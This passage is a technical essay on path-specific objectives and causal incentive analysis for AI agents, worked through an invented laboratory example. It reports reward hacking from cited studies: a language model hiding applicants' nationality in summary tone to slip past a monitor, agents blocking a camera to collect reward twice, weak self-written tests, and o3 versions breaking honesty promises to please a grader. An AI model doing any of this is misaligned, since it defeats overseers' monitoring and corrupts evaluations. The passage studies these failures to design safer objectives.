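Robins and Richardson describe how to observe a nested response directly. Researchers would withhold the treatment, record the intermediate variable, return each subject to their earlier state, and then give the treatment while imposing the recorded value. This is usually impossible with people, particularly when the outcome is death.

A simulator can estimate the counterfactual baseline by reloading a saved state. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) computes direct and indirect effects this way, provided the simulator reproduces the real causal structure. Errors in the simulated structure carry over to the score.

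If a simulator takes all its random numbers from one stream, the run with TEST uses one for measurement error and the run with WAIT doesn't, so every later event receives a different number in the two runs. The default belief then no longer belongs to the same sequence of events. Giving each variable its own stream avoids this.

Even a careful simulation depends on assumptions that no experiment can check. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates a model's testable predictions about interventions from its assumptions about how one individual's responses to different interventions are related. Analysts can change these assumptions without changing the predictions. For example, the programmers of a simulated laboratory must decide whether a sample that causes a false reading on one instrument would also cause one on the other. Their decision defines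 how a purely simulated world works, but it is a guess if the simulation models a real laboratory.

Designers can sometimes split the action into parts that affect different variables. Robins and Richardson discuss a version of the smoking example in which nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other components of tobacco have no effect on blood pressure. Nicotine-free cigarettes would then produce the desired combination in real people, and a trial could check the calculation. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) generalises this by giving each arrow out of the treatment its own copy of the treatment. In *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025), one component acts on the intermediate variable and another on the outcome.

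Splitting is easier for a software agent than for a smoker because designers write the agent's connections. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, study learners that can send different versions of one input to different mechanisms within the same trial. They stress that this requires a system with a suitable interface. In the laboratory, the designers could pass TEST's reading to the part of the program that infers S and a blank to the part that infers F. This would work even though the reading is a recanting witness, but only if the agent keeps the two inferences separate.

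Designers can also make the default situation actually occur on some questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. On a small random fraction of questions, an automatic system hides the answer, waits for the true outcome and scores the prediction. People read the answers to all other questions, but these earn no reward, so the system has no reason to influence its readers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, represent this with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and only the second affects the reward.

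Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when they were published, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody heard the prediction.

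The laboratory's designers could do the same by erasing PROBE's reading on a random 5% of samples before the agent can use it, and rewarding only those samples. They would have to erase it after the agent has chosen its action, so that the agent can't act differently on the rewarded samples. The reward would be 0 for PROBE and would average 0.278 × 0.05 = 0.014 bits per sample for TEST. This ranks the two actions as the path-specific objective does, without needing a model of the agent's beliefs. Learning would be slow, though, because 95% of the samples provide no reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second system a question after hiding the first one's answer. Similarly, a second agent that still knew the donor could undo the erasure by passing that information on.

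### Using an opportunity without creating it

An agent sometimes gains access to restricted knowledge without seeking it. Farquhar and colleagues examine the physical equivalent in a small experiment where an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person stands on the short path, beside a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
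|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the episode ends | Reward 1, and the episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its actions with the person fixed on the short path. The short path is then worthless and barging gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

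In a second version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time and so occasionally barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short path, which raises its average return to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues also compute a return, hidden from the agents, that subtracts 11 for barging. The ordinary agent gets −1 by that measure, the path-specific agent without random actions gets 1, and the one with random actions gets 0.9. The accidents lower the last agent's return, but it would be lower still if the agent did not take the short path afterwards.

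This behaviour depends on when the designers fix the delicate state. In their text, Farquhar and colleagues suggest fixing it at its initial value, but their table of schemes uses its value at the current step. The agent in the experiment adapts because its baseline resets. If the baseline stayed at the initial value, the agent would treat the person as standing on the path even after the person fell into the river, and would always take the long way round.

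### Resetting the baseline over time

For an agent that gathers information, the corresponding accident is learning something about the donor. Suppose the agent has become 80% sure of F, and the next sample comes from the same donor but has its own permitted bit. With K_F at 0.8, the assay leaves the agent 80% sure of the new bit, a gain of 1 − H(0.2) = 0.278 bits without any test. The objective counts this gain if the baseline resets to the agent's current belief, but counts it as 0 if the baseline stays at the even odds from the start of the run.

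A third option is to simulate the default from the start of the run to the present. The recorded belief then includes anything the agent would have learned by waiting. The table gives the credit, in bits, for donor knowledge on the next assay when the agent takes no further action.

| How the agent learned about the donor | Initial belief kept fixed | WAIT simulated from the start | Reset to current belief |
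|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes the donor's identity regardless | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent becomes 80% sure through its own permitted work | 0 | 0 | 0.278 |
| A random exploratory action happens to be PROBE | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Simulating WAIT from the start best matches a rule against learning through the agent's own access to restricted facts. It credits public information but nothing the agent found out for itself. However, the simulated run drifts further from the real one over time and so becomes harder to estimate.

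Refusing credit can also lead the agent to run useless tests. Suppose it has learned exactly who the donor is from an accidental PROBE. The next assay will then reveal the new permitted bit with certainty, so TEST can add nothing. With a baseline from the start of the run, TEST still scores 0.278 bits and WAIT scores 0, so the agent chooses TEST. With a reset baseline, both score 1 bit, and a small penalty per test is enough to make the agent wait.

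The same choice arises in work on side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* distinguishes between a baseline in which the agent has never acted and a stepwise baseline, which branches off from the previous state. The first can lead to offsetting, in which the agent completes its task and then undoes the result to get back to the baseline. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so a penalty for deviating from that outcome gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt. A stepwise baseline prevents this, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that it also removes the incentive for useful offsetting, such as preventing a delayed side effect of an earlier action.

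A path-specific objective does not reward this kind of offsetting under either baseline, because the score of the current action does not depend on the agent's actual belief about the restricted variable. The agent therefore gains nothing by forgetting the donor's identity.

Resetting has a different weakness, because it lets small amounts of restricted knowledge accumulate. Each tested and assayed sample from the same donor gives the agent another independent indication of F that is correct 80% of the time. After one such sample, the agent's knowledge of the donor is worth 0.278 bits on the next assay. This rises to an average of 0.461 bits after two samples and 0.594 after three. Each reset makes the agent's latest belief the new baseline, so the objective comes to credit most of what it was meant to exclude, even though no single action was rewarded for its effect on K_F.

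Resetting also requires designers to keep each step's score separate, as in the example with two reagents. A reset baseline suits designers who object to the agent seeking the donor's identity but accept it using what it happens to know. Designers who also object to the agent using that knowledge need a baseline from the start of the run.

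## What the graph guarantees, and restricted knowledge gained as a side effect

Once designers have chosen a baseline, they can give a short proof that any agent maximising the path-specific objective has no instrumental control incentive on the restricted beliefs. The proof does not rule out the agent gaining restricted knowledge as a side effect. For example, under this objective the laboratory agent chooses TEST, reads the assay and finishes 80% sure who gave the sample.

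### The argument

The proof rests on four premises.

1. The causal graph is right.
2. The designers have cut every path from the action to the restricted belief nodes.
3. The baseline values of those nodes do not depend on the action.
4. The agent acts optimally for the path-specific objective.

Given the first three premises, no action can change K_F in the modified model, so that model contains no instrumental control incentive on K_F. The fourth premise connects the model to the agent, whose incentives Farquhar and colleagues infer from it. A more capable agent might think of more uses for the donor's identity, but none of them would raise its score.

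*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the result to intention. The earlier test checked whether the agent would accept another action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Carey adds a "subtractive" test, which checks whether the chosen action would do as badly as the alternative if it lost its influence on the variable. Under the ordinary reward, PROBE would earn less than TEST if it no longer changed K_F, so the agent's preference for PROBE over TEST shows subtractive intent to influence K_F. Both kinds of intent require a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility, so cutting the path rules out both.

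Carey also covers agents that make several decisions, where whether an incentive exists at one step can depend on what the agent does at another. For example, if a combination lock opens on 9, 9, an agent that has entered 9 has an incentive to control the second digit, but an agent that has entered 8 has none, since no second digit will open the lock. Carey proves that designers don't have to check every such case, because they can treat all decisions except one as ordinary variables. If no path runs from the remaining decision through X to the utility, the agent has no incentive on X at that decision, whatever policy it follows elsewhere.

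### A baseline that follows the action

Suppose the graph is right, but a fault in the scoring software copies the agent's real belief about F into the baseline on a fraction w of samples. PROBE then scores w bits on average, while TEST still scores 0.278, so the agent switches to PROBE once the fault affects more than 27.8% of samples.

The incentive appears much sooner, at any w above zero. Knowing F would then raise TEST's score from 0.278 to 0.278 + 0.722w, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on K_F even while it still chooses TEST. Carey notes that the graph does not show how strong an incentive is. A small breach of the third premise therefore means the proof no longer applies, but it may not change what the agent does. At w = 1, the objective is no longer path-specific, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, substituting values from the environment's actual dynamics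 recovers the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective.

Violations of the second premise are harder to find because information can travel in forms nobody thought to include in the graph. Experiments at Google DeepMind produced a clear example.

### MONA and the nationality hidden in a loan summary

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the same incentive criterion to a different problem. In multi-step reward hacking, an agent earns a high total reward through a strategy its designers would reject, and at least two of its steps are needed together. An early step might weaken the test that a later step has to pass. The remedy, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), stops rewards from later steps from counting towards earlier ones. Each action is chosen to maximise

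r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those that an overseer recognises as useful. No path runs from the current action through later states to this objective. By the graphical criterion, the agent therefore has an incentive to control the current state and reward but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has incentives on all of them.

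In the experiment closest to the laboratory example, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model reviews invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based only on the rewritten text. A second model monitors the rewriting and penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time.

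With ordinary reinforcement learning, the monitor almost never penalised the model, yet the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a small loan and steady job favourably for a Welsh applicant, whose loan it should accept, but cast doubt on the same facts for an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

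Designers drawing a graph of this system might have included an arrow for explicit mentions of nationality and cut it, but they probably would not have drawn one for tone. A laboratory agent could likewise record the donor's identity in the wording of a note about the sample, and later use the note to interpret the assay.

MONA also shows what goes wrong when a supposedly independent quantity depends on the action's consequences. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task, then calculated the approval by scoring its loan decision. The frozen copy responded to the summary's tone, so the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary. Myopia alone did not prevent this because the approval included the outcome.

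A diagram can hide this fault. Carey gives the example of a Q-learner, an agent that estimates the total future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the agent as maximising future reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If we draw it as maximising the estimate, its effect on that state looks like a side effect, even though the agent and its behaviour are the same. An approval score calculated from a simulated future can look harmless for the same reason if the diagram leaves out the simulation.

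The other two experiments concern tampering with evaluation. In one, a model writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary training produced correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the other experiment, an agent in a grid world, monitored by a camera, has to push one block into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera with one block so they could collect the reward twice, while the MONA agent pushed in a single block.

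MONA cuts paths by time, whereas a path-specific objective cuts them by the variables they pass through. As noted earlier, a myopic laboratory agent with no approval reward picks TEST before the assay. If the assay result is already available, PROBE earns the full bit at once, so the myopic agent picks PROBE. A path-specific objective still scores PROBE 0. MONA's approval reward would also have to leave out the usefulness of the donor's identity, because an overseer who estimated PROBE's value honestly would approve of it.

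### Whether training produces an agent that pursues the objective

The fourth premise is about the agent. Training selects an agent that scores well, and several aims can lead to the same score. An agent that cares about learning S by permitted routes chooses TEST, and so does an agent that cares only about the number the scoring software reports, as long as the software works.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for the second kind of agent. It calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the developers' intentions behave alike, so training cannot penalise one without penalising the other.

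To separate them, the researchers train two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy reads that the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers prefer its opposite, while the other copy reads the reverse. The documents describe only preferences, not how a model responded to them, so the model has no example behaviour to imitate. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right target each time on short Python tasks.

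They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete it only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
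| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The average over 14 coding evaluations showed the same trend, with disputed preferences as trivial as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Training gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

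Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and these versions of o3 lacked safety training, so they are poor evidence about released models. The results still show that designers can't infer an agent's aim from a good training score. Suppose a reward-seeking laboratory agent came to believe that the scoring software had the copying fault described above on half of all samples. It would expect 0.5 bits from PROBE and switch to it, even if the software was working perfectly.

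Reward-seeking does not necessarily break the fourth premise, because a reward-seeker with accurate beliefs about a sound scoring system is optimal for the path-specific objective. But its good behaviour then depends on that system being secure. If the agent can edit the file that holds the baseline, there is a path from its action through the file to its reward, and designers have to include that path in the graph.

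### What the agent learns without seeking it

Even if all four premises hold, the agent can acquire restricted knowledge. After TEST and the assay, the agent is exactly as sure of F as it is of S, because the assay shows whether the two match. It therefore gains the same 0.278 bits about the donor as about S. The agent did not choose TEST to learn about the donor, but it learns more about the donor as the permitted measurement improves.

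| Error rate of TEST | Gain about S (bits) | Leak about F (bits) | Final confidence about F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 90% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If the test is error-free, the agent knows the donor's identity as surely as if it had chosen PROBE, even though the objective has removed every reward for reading F.

The leak is also unnecessary here. It comes entirely from the assay, which adds nothing about S without knowledge of the donor. An agent that did not look at the assay would still finish with 0.278 bits about S and none about F. The path-specific objective gives the same score either way, so the agent has no reason to avoid looking. Designers who object to the agent having information about F, and not only to its seeking it, need a separate limit on how much it learns about F in total.

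An outside observer could think the agent was seeking the donor's identity. If it were offered several versions of TEST, it would always choose the one with the lowest error rate, which also reveals the most about F.

### The objection from correlated variables

Farquhar and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman with identifying, in 2021, the general problem that an agent may systematically influence a variable that shares information with its utility, even without an incentive to do so. Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to maximise what those players spend. A player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers score each choice of opponent by what the player would buy if they still held their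 original opinion of the weapons.

This works if the two weapons are swords that handle alike. The player learns the same skills from either match, so the only relevant difference is the change in opinion, which doesn't count toward the score. Now suppose one weapon is a sword and the other an expensive mace. The player also learns how to use a weapon by watching an opponent use it. The invented prices are 1 for the sword and 5 for the mace, and the game records two kinds of match.

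| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Opinion afterwards | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Unchanged | 1 |
| Mace | Mace | Favours the mace | 5 |

The score for the mace match requires a prediction for a player who has learned to use the mace but whose opinion is unchanged, a combination that never occurs. The game's predictor gives 1 if it attributes spending to opinion and 5 if it attributes spending to skill. Both predictors fit the data perfectly, but with the second one the agent keeps showing players the mace as if nobody had changed its objective. A few real players might have the missing combination, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' strength and buys the mace for its looks. The game would then choose everybody's opponents based on that artist's behaviour.

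The same problem could arise in the laboratory. PROBE always leaves the agent certain of F, so there are no records of its belief about S after PROBE with K_F at 1/2. A program that learned to predict scores from such records might attribute the gain to the action itself and give PROBE a full bit. The laboratory's designers avoid this because they can use Bayes' rule to calculate how K_S depends on K_F. For a large neural network, they would have to learn that dependence from data.

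The researchers who defined the concept accept that an agent can still influence a variable it has no incentive to control. Carey and colleagues originally called the concept a control incentive, and the later name, instrumental control incentive, distinguishes it from control as a side effect. This answers the objection as a matter of definition, but it doesn't help the game's designers, whose agent behaves just as it would if it were trying to change players' opinions.

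In another example from the same debate, the method stops a recommender from changing a user's opinions to get more clicks. The recommender queues five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click each cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability 0.4, and if they do, they become so fond of pandas that they click all the rest. Five panda posts bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, against 0.97 for five cat posts. If the recommender must score posts as if the user's opinion of pandas never changes, the panda posts score only 0.66 and it chooses cats. But if every available post changed the user's opinions, no way of scoring the posts could prevent that.

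### Stability and the recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that removing the incentive to control a variable makes an agent safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it does not harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already think critically while being influenced from many directions, but they warn that stability is hard to prove and that a single counterexample can disprove it.

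In the laboratory example, the agent's belief about the donor is not stable, because ordinary work on S changes it. If the assay measured S alone instead of S XOR F, the same agent running the same TEST would learn nothing about the donor. Whether a restricted belief is stable depends on whether the evidence for permitted facts also bears on restricted ones, and inspecting the agent's incentives cannot show whether it does.

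Farquhar and colleagues' 2022 content-recommendation simulation, adapted from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, shows an unstable variable in a larger system. It has ten types of user and ten topics. At each step, small neural networks choose topics for a sample of users and earn a reward of 1 for every click. A click makes that type of user more loyal, so they appear more often, and users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The networks learn from each step, and every ten steps copies of the best-performing networks replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and loyalty as legitimate to build. They applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which networks to copy, so having changed users' preferences did not improve a network's chance of being copied.

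Across 100 random seeds, the reduction in drift mentioned earlier came with little loss of accuracy in predicting clicks, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. Drift still continued, and some occurred even when topics were chosen at random, because seeing a topic makes users like it more in this simulation. Accurate recommendations speed this up by showing people more of what they already like. As with TEST, doing the permitted task better causes more of the side effect.

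The older remedy of moving networks between simulated environments shows the same connection. It slowed learning at first, and preferences drifted less. Later it made the networks more accurate than those they were compared with, and preferences ended up drifting more.

### Deception without intent

Work on deception faces the same gap between an agent's aims and its effects. Sahbane and colleagues take their definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues. One agent deceives a second about a statement if it intentionally causes the second agent's decision, the second agent falsely believes the statement, and the first agent does not believe it. The definition infers beliefs from behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed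 the statement to be false.

A path-specific objective targets the first of these conditions. In the signalling game described earlier, cutting the arrow to the opponent's choice made weak signallers retreat honestly, but only because they preferred to retreat. In an invented variant where both types earn 1 for defending, the signaller always defends, even with the arrow cut. An opponent who attacks only after a retreat therefore never attacks, and mistakes the signaller for a strong one in the 10% of games where it is weak. The opponent's belief in those games is as false as if it had been deceived, but by the definition this is not deception, because the signaller would defend whatever the opponent did.

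### Impact incentives

Carey gives a name to what the instrumental control incentive leaves out. An impact incentive exists on a variable W if every optimal policy π moves it far enough from its value under a baseline policy π′:

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c

for some setting of the random inputs, where δ measures distance and c is a threshold above zero. It makes no difference whether moving W helps the agent. The graphical criterion is correspondingly wider. A diagram permits an impact incentive on W whenever directed paths run from the decision to W and from the decision to a utility node, even if no path runs from W to the utility.

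Here W is the laboratory agent's final belief about the donor, after the assay, and the agent's utility is the path-specific score. TEST affects both, but the final belief about F has no effect on the score, so the diagram permits an impact incentive on that belief but no instrumental control incentive. With WAIT as the baseline, TEST moves the belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, a distance of 0.3, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.3.

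The two concepts address different concerns. Carey's example is a recommender whose users discover new interests. Designers who object only to manipulation can use a path-specific objective and let users' tastes drift. If they fear that other people's posts will draw users into political extremism, they may want the recommender to resist the drift. Penalizing distance from a baseline would make it do so, but would also give it an instrumental control incentive over the penalized variable. A laboratory agent with such a penalty would have a reason to leave the assay unread after TEST, but it would also gain from any flaw in how the designers measured its belief.

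Measuring a side effect can be easier than calculating a path-specific score. Carey notes that designers can estimate the difference between two policies by experiment if they compare the variable's overall distribution under each, instead of pairing outcomes for the same random inputs. The laboratory could run TEST on some samples and WAIT on others, then compare how often the agent can name the donor. It would find 80% after TEST and 50% after WAIT.

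## What happens when the causal model is wrong

The agent is guaranteed to have no incentive to control its restricted beliefs only if the designers' causal graph is correct. Some mistakes in the graph only change how much reward the agent gets for permitted knowledge. Others restore its incentive to learn about the donor, and the scores may still look normal.

### Errors sorted by their consequences

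In the mildest mistakes, the graph is correct but a function or a probability is wrong. Suppose the designers record the agent's default belief about the donor as 0.6 instead of 0.5. After the assay, the substituted belief about S is 0.6 or 0.4, so WAIT and PROBE each score 1 − H(0.6) = 0.029 bits without any real learning. TEST scores 0.281 bits instead of 0.278. These scores are wrong, but PROBE still earns no more than WAIT, because the recorded belief is 0.6 whatever the agent does.

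Such errors can still lead the agent to choose poorly among permitted actions. Suppose a second instrument misreads S 25% of the time, but the designers' model puts its error rate at 10%. Using this instrument then counts as learning 0.531 bits under the objective, so the agent prefers it to TEST, but the agent actually learns only 0.189 bits.

A wrong function is more dangerous when the model has to learn it from data in which two routes always occur together. In the earlier example of the sword and the mace, the objective failed even though the graph was correct, because the predictor attributed the effect to the wrong route.

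Adding a nonexistent path to the causal model prevents some permitted learning. Designers who wrongly suspect that TEST's reading reveals the donor's identity might restrict the reading and hold it at its default value, blank. TEST would then score 0, the same as WAIT, before the small penalty per test, so the agent would never run it. The agent would lose up to 0.278 bits of permitted information per sample, but the mistake would give it no reason to seek the donor's identity.

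If the causal model omits a real path, a path-specific objective built from it leaves in place the incentive it was meant to remove. Carey gives an example in which a decision D is 0 or 1, a variable W copies it, and the utility is U = W + D. A second diagram omits the arrow from W to U and sets U = 2D. Both models give a utility of 2 for the best decision, D = 1. In the true model, holding W at the value it would have had under D = 0 lowers the utility to 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on W. The second diagram shows no such incentive. A path-specific objective built from that diagram to protect W would leave the formula for U unchanged, because W does not appear in it, and the agent would still get a utility of 2 for choosing D = 1.

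### An instrument setting that reveals the donor

The laboratory agent now has another action, CALIBRATE, which measures the tissue's acidity and returns a setting C, either 0 or 1. C indicates whether to invert the assay result. Acidity differs between the donors, so C equals F with probability q.

The designers regard C as a fact about the instrument. They draw arrows from A to C and from C to K_S, and they leave C off the list of restricted nodes. The scoring software keeps K_F at 1/2, as it should, but it uses the actual setting to interpret the assay. If C is 0, the software takes the assay result as the value of S, and if C is 1, it takes the opposite. This is right with probability q, so K_S ends up at q or 1 − q, and the score is

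1 − H(q)

The agent learns exactly as much about F, because reading C moves its belief about the donor from 1/2 to q or 1 − q.

| q | Score for CALIBRATE, and information gained about F (bits) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | TEST |
| 0.7 | 0.119 | TEST |
| 0.8 | 0.278 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | CALIBRATE |
| 0.95 | 0.714 | CALIBRATE |
| 1 | 1 | CALIBRATE |

The agent prefers CALIBRATE to TEST once q exceeds 0.8. At q = 0.95, CALIBRATE scores 0.714 bits and leaves the agent 95% sure who gave the sample, although PROBE still scores 0. If the designers had used the correct graph, they would have held C at its blank default value, and CALIBRATE would also have scored 0.

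TEST also leaves the agent fairly sure of the donor once the assay result is in, but this side effect doesn't change its score. CALIBRATE's score comes from revealing the donor, so an agent offered a choice of calibration routines would pick the one that tracks the donor most closely. The agent has this incentive even when q is too low to make CALIBRATE the best single action. If the agent could both calibrate and test the same sample, a setting with q = 0.6 would raise its score from 0.278 to 0.297 bits.

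### Reversed arrows and hidden common causes

A reversed arrow removes one path and adds another, so its effect depends on which of the two matters. Suppose the laboratory agent forms a belief about the donor, writes a note based on that belief, and later uses the note to interpret the assay. Under the correct model, holding K_F at its default value also removes information about the donor from the note, so PROBE scores 0. Designers who reverse the arrow assume that the note informs the belief, so they replace K_F but leave the note as the agent actually wrote it. PROBE then earns the full bit again unless they also restrict the note.

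The opposite mistake is safer but wasteful. If the note comes first, it may also contain TEST's reading. Designers who wrongly think the agent writes it from K_F would recompute it from the default belief, lose the reading, and give TEST a score of 0.

Hidden common causes can bias the functions that designers estimate from records. In the earlier clinic example, the patients' age made the better treatment look useless. Belief nodes add another difficulty, because an agent can learn from any correlation, whatever its cause.

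Suppose instead that one donor usually gives samples in summer and the other in winter, that the calibration corrects for room temperature, and that acidity is unrelated to the donor. The setting may still match the donor in 95% of samples, and CALIBRATE again scores 0.714 bits. The donor does not affect the setting, so designers who look only for causes of C that involve F will find none. Their diagram is missing an arrow from the setting to the agent's belief about the donor.

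### Variables at the wrong grain, and new concepts

A node can also combine things that designers would want to treat differently. Suppose the calibration has two parts. One tracks the donor with probability 0.95, and the other lowers TEST's error rate from 0.2 to 0.1 by focusing the instrument it uses. The agent can calibrate and then run TEST.

| How the graph represents the calibration | Score for calibrating and testing (bits) |
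|---|---|
| One permitted node | 0.829 |
| One restricted node | 0.278 |
| Two nodes, with only the donor-tracking part restricted | 0.531 |

With a single node, the designers must either reward knowledge of the donor or discard a legitimate improvement in the measurement. The hidden nationality in the loan summaries was a similar problem, because a diagram with one node for the summary's text could not separate its tone from the facts about income.

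A graph that starts out right can also become wrong when the agent forms new concepts. Suppose the agent discovers that the laboratory files samples by a rule the designers don't know about. The rack and the day of the week, each coded as a bit, are individually independent of the donor's identity, but their XOR equals it. An agent that looks up both can interpret the assay perfectly and earns the full bit unless the designers add the pair to the restricted list.

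An agent might also merge concepts, for example by sorting samples into four types instead of representing S and F separately. The software would then have no belief about the donor to replace. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that a change in the set of variables is not naturally an intervention on a causal model. Results about agents that adapt to interventions therefore don't cover such changes.

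### What data can settle

Observational data are rarely enough to identify a single causal graph, so Park and Lee work with a class of graphs that cannot be told apart using the data, and search for actions that could be optimal in at least one of them.

Experiments on the agent's decision may not be enough to reveal an error in the causal model. Carey's two diagrams give the same distribution over D, W and U under every policy, so designers could not discover the missing arrow by randomising D. They would have to set W directly. With D set to 1 and W set to 0, the utility is 1 if the arrow exists and 2 if it doesn't. Carey gives a second pair of diagrams that differ in the direction of one arrow and also give the same distribution under every policy.

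*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a medical example. An AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise an outcome Y that also depends on blood pressure, Z. The system knows exactly how each treatment affects the joint distribution of Z and Y. Two causal models fit this knowledge but make different predictions about what would happen if a second drug fixed Z at 1.

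| Model | Average Y under treatment 0, with Z fixed at 1 | Average Y under treatment 1, with Z fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A path-specific objective likewise imposes a value on an intermediate variable, so it can run into the same ambiguity. Bellot and colleagues show that the data still limit treatment 1's advantage to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. That range is too wide to rule out either treatment here, but in other cases the range from the data can settle the choice. It tends to be more informative when the imposed value of Z is common in the data.

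### Why curiosity finds the errors

Information gain is often largest in the parts of the laboratory where people have tested the causal model least, so a curious agent is likely to come across missing arrows that an ordinary agent may never encounter. Once the bonuses that Caron and colleagues study have faded for familiar equipment, the remaining rewards come from instruments and procedures that the agent has not yet tried, which the designers may also know little about.

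A causal model that is right about 95% of instruments can still be wrong about nearly every action the agent takes, because the agent chooses the instrument with the highest score. Suppose each new instrument has an independent 5% chance of tracking the donor with 95% accuracy, and otherwise measures S as well as TEST does. The chance that at least one instrument tracks the donor is 40% with 10 instruments and 92% with 50. An agent that knows the scores will always pick such an instrument when there is one, because it offers 0.714 bits and the others offer 0.278.

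The information-gain bonus also shrinks when the agent is certain of something false. If its beliefs rule out any connection between the setting and the donor, it expects to learn nothing from checking, so the bonus gives it no reason to look for the mistake.

### When the agent learns the graph that scores it

Designers might hope that the agent will correct their graph as it explores. Some agents already earn rewards for learning causal structure. Aoun Durand, Joffily and Khamassi (2024), in *Incentivizing Exploration With Causal Curiosity as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe one that repeats the following steps:

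1. act and add the result to a record of past data;
2. run a causal discovery algorithm on the whole record to get a new graph;
3. collect an intrinsic reward equal to the distance between the new graph and the previous one.

The agent learns separate values for task rewards and causal curiosity, and the weight on curiosity declines over time. It did about 2% better at blackjack than a standard reinforcement-learning agent. In an environment with three variables and linear relationships, the distance between successive graphs fell towards zero.

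This reward is for changing the graph, whether or not the change makes it more accurate. If an arrow appears and disappears as data come in, each change earns reward. Aoun Durand and colleagues argue that the changes stop because the discovery algorithm, PC, converges to the true graph. Convergence requires correct statistical tests and faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only where the graph's structure makes them so.

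The laboratory violates faithfulness because the assay result depends on S and F together but is independent of each one alone. PC drops the link between two variables when they test as independent, so with enough data it would delete both arrows into the assay result and miss the mechanism that makes the donor's identity useful.

If the learned graph also determines the agent's score, the agent's experiments influence the rule that scores them. Suppose the software restricts C as soon as it detects from the data that the setting tracks the donor. With 10 samples left and q at 0.95, the agent expects to score 0.714 bits per sample if the connection goes undetected and 0.278 if it is detected. An experiment that exposed the connection would lower its expected score by about 4.4 bits. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the graph and a reason to avoid the experiment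 that would correct the graph.

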